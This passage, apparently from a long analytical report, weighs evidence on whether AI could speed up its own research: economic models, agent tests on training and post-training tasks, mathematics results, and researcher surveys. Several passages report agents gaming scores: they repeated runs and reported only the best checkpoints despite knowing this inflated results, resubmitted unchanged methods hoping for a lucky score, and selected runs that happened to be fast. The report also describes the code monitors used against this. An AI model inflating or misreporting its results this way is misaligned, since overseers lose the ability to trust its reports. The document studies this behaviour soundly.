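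The rate of software progress matters even more. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's more recent best guess, the returns would be about 2, or 0.67 if only labour grows. For the returns to reach 1 with labour alone, software would have to become more than 30 times as efficient every year. These data cannot exclude that rate, which is within Ho's range of 2 to 50.

### How much each new model must help

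Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold in a form that companies could check against their own experience, with the figures of 15 and 9 per cent a point mentioned earlier. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software

They take the returns to be 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that doubling software efficiency gives the same gain. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1, so each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. In other words, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must more than double research effort.

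The current figure of 9 per cent a point comes from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the reported gain would have been more than ninefold.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own output, and the whole laboratory's progress also depends on experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

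Estimates differ on how much a gain in individual productivity speeds up a whole laboratory. Anthropic claims that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity, about ten times what it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticises this claim. Redwood Research guesses that researchers who worked five times faster would be enough, and says that a model by the AI Futures Project seems to imply about eight times. An eightfold gain would double the pace if labour accounted for a third of effort, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Anthropic's figure implies that labour's share is less than a fifth, and Redwood Research's implies more than two-fifths.

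Other parts of the calibration are just as uncertain. The figure of 1 for returns leaves out the recent growth in inference for research. If that growth has made effort grow much faster than software efficiency, returns are lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. The assumption that better software raises capability as much as extra compute does may also fail, because some of the most important software gains work only in large training runs.

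But the 9 per cent figure is an average over about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The first model that can carry out a whole project might add far more than the average, so progress could cross the threshold even if the average is still well below it.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

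Most of these models treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI progress contributes to research by increasing both the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) and the amount of work that a given amount of inference compute achieves on those tasks (efficiency).

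A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI systems to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether research accelerates in the long run.

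Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth in inference efficiency, 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, by the growth in laboratories' staff, 0.86 a year. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold.

Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so the capability returns have to be estimated indirectly. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that AI models can complete at least half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. This length doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After allowing for how much the remaining human tasks delay the rest, Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45.

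Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on published estimates and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, which is a more reliable finding than the 49 per cent.

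The rate of efficiency progress causes nearly half of the uncertainty. Tadepalli combines four estimates, three of which are close to 1 a year. The fourth, 0.09, includes only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues say work equally well at every scale. If these were the only software improvements possible with a fixed supply of chips, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and no explosion would be possible in the model. The data also cover different periods, and METR's tasks may not represent the work that laboratory researchers do.

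The model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also does not cover a world in which AI does all the research, because people in the model always keep some of the tasks.

The model's most important omission is experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's figures allow a rough correction. With compute included, past research effort grew by 1.15 a year rather than 0.86. If σ is 1 and the supply of experiment compute is fixed, both returns then fall to a third of their original values.

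| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's estimates | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Counting compute as part of past effort | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Also holding experiment compute fixed, with σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The middle row applies if thinking can easily replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's baseline. The efficiency returns then fall somewhat short of the threshold, but by much less than the uncertainty in the data. In the bottom row, both returns are below 1. For the efficiency returns to reach 1 there, past efficiency progress would need to have been nearly four times as fast as Tadepalli's central estimate, which is well outside the range used in the simulations.

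## Tests of AI systems as researchers, in machine learning and mathematics

Tests of AI systems as researchers provide the most direct evidence of how research responds to intelligence. An evaluator can give a stronger and a weaker model the same problem, chips and budget and compare the results, or give one model ten times the budget. Economists have never observed human researchers becoming several times more able while their equipment stayed the same. However, the tests so far cover only a few research problems, and the tested models go out of date within months.

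### Speeding up a small training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is a suitable test of AI systems as researchers because it resembles the pre-training of larger models, results take only minutes to check, and people's past results are available for comparison.

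In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare people with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It estimated that people need about 16 hours to cut the training time by a further 1 per cent, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an automated analysis of the records. At $150 an hour that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a recent record, in which training took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on chips and its own reasoning.

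METR summarises the result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the models had only picked out runs that happened to be fast. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, which is equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

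The agents' gains soon levelled off. When METR assumed that a 1 per cent improvement costs people $10,000 instead of $2,500, GPT-5.5's horizon rose from $2,300 to $9,400. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the agent's own improvement, 0.92 per cent after spending $2,300 and 0.94 per cent after $9,400. The agent therefore gained almost nothing from the last $7,100, while a contestant working at the usual rate of $2,500 per 1 per cent would have gained nearly 3 per cent.

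A shortage of experiments does not explain this. The agents could use 32 H100s at any time, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of which changed the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but thought most were minor adjustments of little use for other models.

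The human contestants used far less compute. The two whom METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of theirs. They reported spending 24 hours per record on a sample of six. At that rate, their time for all 25 was worth about $90,000, so chips made up around 7 per cent of the total cost, compared with about 70 per cent of research spending for compute at AI companies. One of the contestants said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

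Research evidently depends less on compute when the models being studied are small, since the compute for a two-minute experiment costs little compared with the time of the person who designs it. Small experiments can still lead to ideas that are useful elsewhere. Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for the speedrun, cut the time by 21 per cent and has since become widely used outside it.

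The contest also shows little sign of ideas getting harder to find. Each 1 per cent improvement took people about as much work when training lasted a minute and a half as when it lasted three minutes, which corresponds to a β of about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### Why running an agent twice does not double the gain

Even if an agent does better than a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. METR's "apple-picking" model explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher.

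Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements of 0.1 per cent each. People can find any of them for $250 each, while an agent can find only 15, but for $100 each. After spending $1,500, the agent has gained 1.5 per cent, which would have cost $3,750 in human work. Spending more on the agent gains nothing, because a second run finds the same 15 improvements. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,750, because people with that budget can match its gain.

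The model also predicts that agents will do worse on a program that other agents have already improved. Earlier work by people should not affect how agents compare with people, as long as people have made easy and hard improvements alike. The speedrun record that METR's agents started from already included some improvements by AI, so the results may understate what the same agents could do with a program that AI had not yet improved.

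The CES models treat research labour as a single quantity, so they don't distinguish between adding agents and making agents more capable. In the apple-picking account, more agents of the same ability soon add nothing, however many chips they have, but a more capable agent can find improvements that the others can't. Someone who saw only that extra agents had stopped helping might blame a shortage of compute. The speedrun results fit this account fairly well, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvement with the same budget that let Opus 4.8 find a 1.5 per cent improvement.

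An AI system's ability also matters when people work with it. METR ran a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which it randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives an existing model extra training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is large for a change of assistant. However, the result comes from one small task, and active work may not include time spent waiting for runs to finish.

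### Inventing a training method

The speedrun mostly rewards small improvements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could make a larger one. The agents had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes and comes from a recent paper by human researchers. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

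Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain. Fable 5 achieved about 2 per cent, which is effectively no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier techniques.

Both models used some of their compute to repeat nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, although their own reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If scores vary randomly in a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. With more chips, such an agent could repeat more runs and produce more convincing false results.

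Knowing the published method did not enable any model to match its result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing its study, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. In this test, better researchers would therefore have got more from the same chips.

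One failure to match one technique is not much to generalise from, but tests closer to a laboratory's real work soon become expensive. OpenRSI, a project building such tests, lists sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2 per H100-hour, the largest costs about $42,000 for each attempt by each model, which limits how many attempts evaluators can run.

### Research questions without a score

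In the speedrun and Epoch AI's test, the agent can judge its progress by a number, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They asked the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the agents' work. Each agent used Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for chips.

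The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from much the same ideas as the authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the weak negative results as findings, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

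Each agent stopped with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent and hours left, so extra compute would have made no difference. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

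More recent models still do better on tasks with a clear score than on tasks without one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that requires no experiments.

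Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks its own staff had done. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra scored 17 points lower when people graded this work by hand. That is a problem for calculations, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, that use the index to convert capability into research labour.

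### Agents that beat experienced researchers

Agents did much better in a study at Anthropic that gave them a clear target and quick experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, received a score, and posted the result for the other agents to read and build on.

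For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. It also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, however, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. Suppose that each human idea and each agent method had the same chance of coming top. With a little over four human ideas per problem, the agents would win about 97 per cent of the time, and would win on all seven problems about four times in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either, and see it as evidence that agents can supply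 promising methods in numbers that people cannot match.

It shows how useful short experiments are. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth of what Epoch AI gave each model in its test. With that much compute, agents found methods that experienced people had missed when relying on thought alone. The agents' scores rose steadily as they learned from earlier results, so they were not just guessing at random. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so a good first idea seems to matter less when the next one can be tried in half an hour.

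The study also needed strict controls, because an automatic score is useful only if it is hard to cheat. Monitors read the agents' code before each experiment, and a separate program scored the models on examples that the agents never saw. Even so, agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts, sometimes by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

### The pace of a whole laboratory

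These tests show what agents do on isolated problems. The closest thing to a company-wide measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

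If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, help from AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Software progress would have had to speed up by more than 80 per cent to add that much, because it was responsible for only part of the old pace. With the growth rates that Ord quotes, a factor of 4 a year from compute and 3 from software, it would have to be about 2.8 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

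The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment does not show how far thinking can replace experiments, because the company's AI systems and its stock of chips both grew. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement. A laboratory that keeps adding chips may also never reach the limit it would hit with a fixed supply.

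### Mathematics, where nobody has to train a model

A mathematician can test an argument by reading it. If the argument is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Neither method requires a training run, so if experiments hold AI research back, extra research labour should speed up mathematics much more than it speeds up AI research.

Mathematics has sped up greatly. In December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four, so the annual rate was 16 times the old record. The comparable figure at Anthropic is a doubling, but it measures how fast test scores rise rather than how many problems are solved.

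djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that agents succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which takes less understanding than a general proof.

OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow shows how far agents can do such work in parallel. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in September. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break, done in less time than AlexNet took to train. The agents could not have split up the work this way if it had been a series of experiments that each depended on the one before. They may also have built on earlier work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge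 of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote that month that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

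Before 2026, mathematicians solved at most a few of the best-known problems a year, even though the field had very able people and did not need large experiments. Progress accelerated when the supply of capable research labour grew rapidly, as one would expect where labour is the main input.

### Costly experiments or unclear answers

Mathematics differs from AI research in its need for compute and also in having results that are unusually easy to check. Agents can therefore discard their own mistakes, so 10,000 of them can work without a supervisor for each. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, this kind of reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding but is hard to apply to choosing a research direction. Today's models may be better at mathematics than at AI research for that reason alone.

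The tests described so far vary in both respects, which makes it possible to compare the two explanations.

| Task | What it takes to try one idea | How to tell whether it worked | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | Writing out an argument | Exact check of each step | Solved many that people had not |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Thought | Human judgement | Worse than people |
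| NanoGPT speedrun | Under two minutes on eight chips | Measured time, with some noise | Gains of 1 to 1.5 per cent, then almost nothing |
| Reducing bad behaviour in small models | About 30 minutes on one chip | Test scores | Better than researchers' untested ideas |
| Inventing a post-training method | Training runs, from a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours | Test scores, with noise | 15 and 2 per cent of the human method's gain |
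| Open-ended research papers | Experiments of the agent's own design | Expert judgement | Two rejections |

Models are not good at judging philosophy, even though it needs few resources for experiments, so unclear answers are an obstacle in their own right. But agents did not get far in the speedrun either, where answers were clear and experiments needed few resources. People had already improved that program dozens of times, whereas nobody had given comparable attention to the faults that agents were trying to fix in the Anthropic study's small models. A third influence on these results is therefore how much earlier researchers have left to find.

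Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that answers can be checked quickly and clearly. In January 2026 an AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote a small program that carries out one of the calculations in AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure. The new version was over 15 per cent better than the best that people had written. Testing such a program requires no training run, only a check that its output is right and a measurement of its speed. The result fits two explanations of what holds AI systems back elsewhere equally well: experiments are slow and expensive, or their results are hard to judge. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test AI systems on a problem with slow, expensive experiments but indisputable results, and then on the same problem with the experiments made cheap.

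The mathematical results also do not show that thinking can be done without compute. They needed no compute for experiments, but developers used large amounts of it to train and run the models. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's thinking. At that price, the 880,000 hours behind the fluid-flow proof would have cost about $3.5 million, though OpenAI's model may well have been more expensive to run. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the same number of hours would have cost $132 million. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but the difference in price helps explain why a company that wanted more thinking would buy chips.

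## What AI researchers say about compute and talent

Several groups have asked AI company employees to guess how a team's results would change if it had better researchers or fewer chips, mostly in small, informal surveys. These employees have seen how much colleagues differ and what happens when compute runs short. AI companies have not published experiments that test this by comparing such teams.

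### Median and best researchers

The most direct evidence on returns to intelligence among people is a survey in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all of a company's staff matched its best person than if they all matched its median one, with compute fixed. They give only a paraphrase of the question. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, the median was 3.25.

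A real company would gain less, because some of its staff are already better than the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that present staff are halfway between the two cases in proportional terms, so bringing everyone up to the level of the best would make research 2.5 times faster (the square root of 6.25).

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson cites the survey as a reason to think that compute limits AI research less than economic estimates suggest. Under the CES formula, with equal weights and today's chips, a speed-up of 2.5 times is possible only if ρ is above about −0.76. The survey therefore counts against the most pessimistic estimates Davidson had heard of, which go down to −1.2, but not against the estimate of −0.4 from manufacturing. At −0.4, a staff of the best researchers would have to be worth about 50 times as many median researchers, and at zero about 40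 times as many. Nobody knows the true ratio well enough to choose between these two values of ρ.

The respondents may also have credited the best researchers' ability for results that were partly due to their resources. If a company gives its best researchers extra chips and assistants, they will achieve more than their ability alone explains. If every researcher were that good, they could not all have more than an average share of those resources.

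Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey to guess how much AI systems better than any person would speed up software progress. They imagine a system that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. Each gap counts as a factor of 3.25, and two multiply to about 10, so they expect such systems to speed up progress ten times as much as equally fast and numerous AI researchers that only match the best human. They argue that ability shows no sign of levelling off among the top researchers. That is a reason to expect some further gain, but eight guesses about people are not enough to establish its size.

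### Losing compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected two informal polls on how people's own research would change with more or less compute. If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to some exponent, each answer implies a value for that exponent.

| Compute | Who answered | Median pace compared with today's | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 185 people on Twitter | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the top | 0.08 to 0.30 |
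| Ten times as much | Six AI safety researchers | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| A tenth as much | Six AI safety researchers | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| A tenth as much | Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment | 0.4 times | 0.40 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought frontier researchers depend more on compute than safety researchers do. By extrapolating, they estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would cut the pace to about 22 per cent of today's. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so they would speed up progress by a factor of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. Working back from the rounded 7 gives an exponent of 0.43. This is about twice what the six researchers' own answer implies, so about half of it comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement.

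Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would about halve the speed of algorithmic progress if the human staff stayed the same. The survey-based exponent gives the same result, since 5^0.43 ≈ 2.0. The unadjusted exponent implies that progress would be only about 1.4 times slower (5^0.22).

If AI systems did all the research, the cut would also reduce the number of researchers, because they would run on the same chips. Greenblatt derives an exponent of 0.32 for the number of AI researchers from the same forecast, which makes the slowdown 5^(0.43 + 0.32), or about 3.3 times. He rounds it up to 3.5, partly because he expects experiments to matter more in an automated laboratory.

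Companies' budgets imply an exponent of about 0.7, at which a fivefold cut in compute would slow research about threefold. This suggests that even human researchers depend on compute more than the poll indicates. However, the poll respondents were judging their own projects, while a company's budget also pays for work such as generating training text.

Taken together, the guesses imply that talent matters a great deal. At an exponent of 0.43, a company would need about 70 times the compute to match the 6.25-fold speed-up from replacing an all-median staff with an all-best one. That is as large as the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3. However, a company can order more chips, but it cannot hire thousands of people as good as its best.

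### Ideas that fail in larger models

Alex Paino, quoted by Epoch AI, remarks that some innovations look good only at small scale, which suggests one reason why researchers want so much compute. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas would improve a large model, and that 9 of those 10 look promising in small experiments, but so do 20 of the other 90. The laboratory then needs larger runs to find out which 9 of the 29 promising ideas work. A researcher who could predict which 20 would fail would save most of the compute used for those runs.

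Greenblatt thinks such predictions are often possible. He points out that researchers first developed the transformer and mixture of experts in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly ten million times smaller than today's largest. He argues that the important question is whether careful small experiments can reveal what will work in large models, even if the benefit is small at first. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

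In that example, OpenAI had already chosen the design, and judging a new one is harder. Greenblatt also accepts that very large advances are probably easier than typical ones to spot in small runs, and that the methods laboratories now keep secret may be much less predictable. Paino's remark is about ordinary innovations, so Paino and Greenblatt may both be right.

### How much people think AI helps them

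Researchers also report how much AI tools already help them. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported that AI had tripled their speed but had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would need to replace them.

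METR gives an example of how AI can speed up work a lot but add little value. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9 weeks. But the academic would probably never have built the website by hand, and might have lost little by not having it.

METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual experiences or strong opinions. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier errors in such estimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

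Less is known about the figure from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reported it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about four times. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic did not publish the question.

Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's post that the fourfold figure could mean either that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. The second claim is much stronger, and Greenblatt estimates that the speedup in that sense is only about 1.55 times.

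### What happened when METR measured the effect

People have misjudged the effect of AI on their work before. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers' estimates of its effect on their time were too favourable by an average of 40 percentage points. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown result is out of date, but the size of the error is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

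METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The two groups therefore worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, far below the threefold speed-up in METR's later survey.

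METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

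The true effect is probably between the trial results and the self-reports. METR's later pilot with Claude Fable 5 avoided task selection by giving everyone the same task, but it compared two AI models and had no group working without AI.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Staff estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. Extra code is not always useful, and researchers still need compute to test useful ideas.

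Greenblatt calculates that if everyone really worked four times faster with the same compute, overall AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. He assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so it would speed up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which would not speed up, so the overall figure is 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3. He considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. If people worked 1.55 times faster, which is his own estimate, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

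In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it similarly found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than they had first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

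### How much weight the answers can bear

Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

The same people can also give inconsistent answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies. The respondents imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times today's pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. But when they estimated the speed-up from each benefit separately, such as catching bugs before an experiment or running smaller experiments, the estimates multiplied to about 14.

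Outsiders may expect less. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 per cent (Cunningham and colleagues, METR 2025).

Many respondents also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's staff were rating their employer's product, and researchers who say talent matters are describing the value of their own profession. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends, who may also have expected very fast progress.

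Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers could answer from experience, and their answers would help show how much each input matters today. But the answers would reveal little about how far thinking can replace compute. In the CES formula, doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 1.41 if ρ is 0 and by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, a difference too small for any manager to notice.
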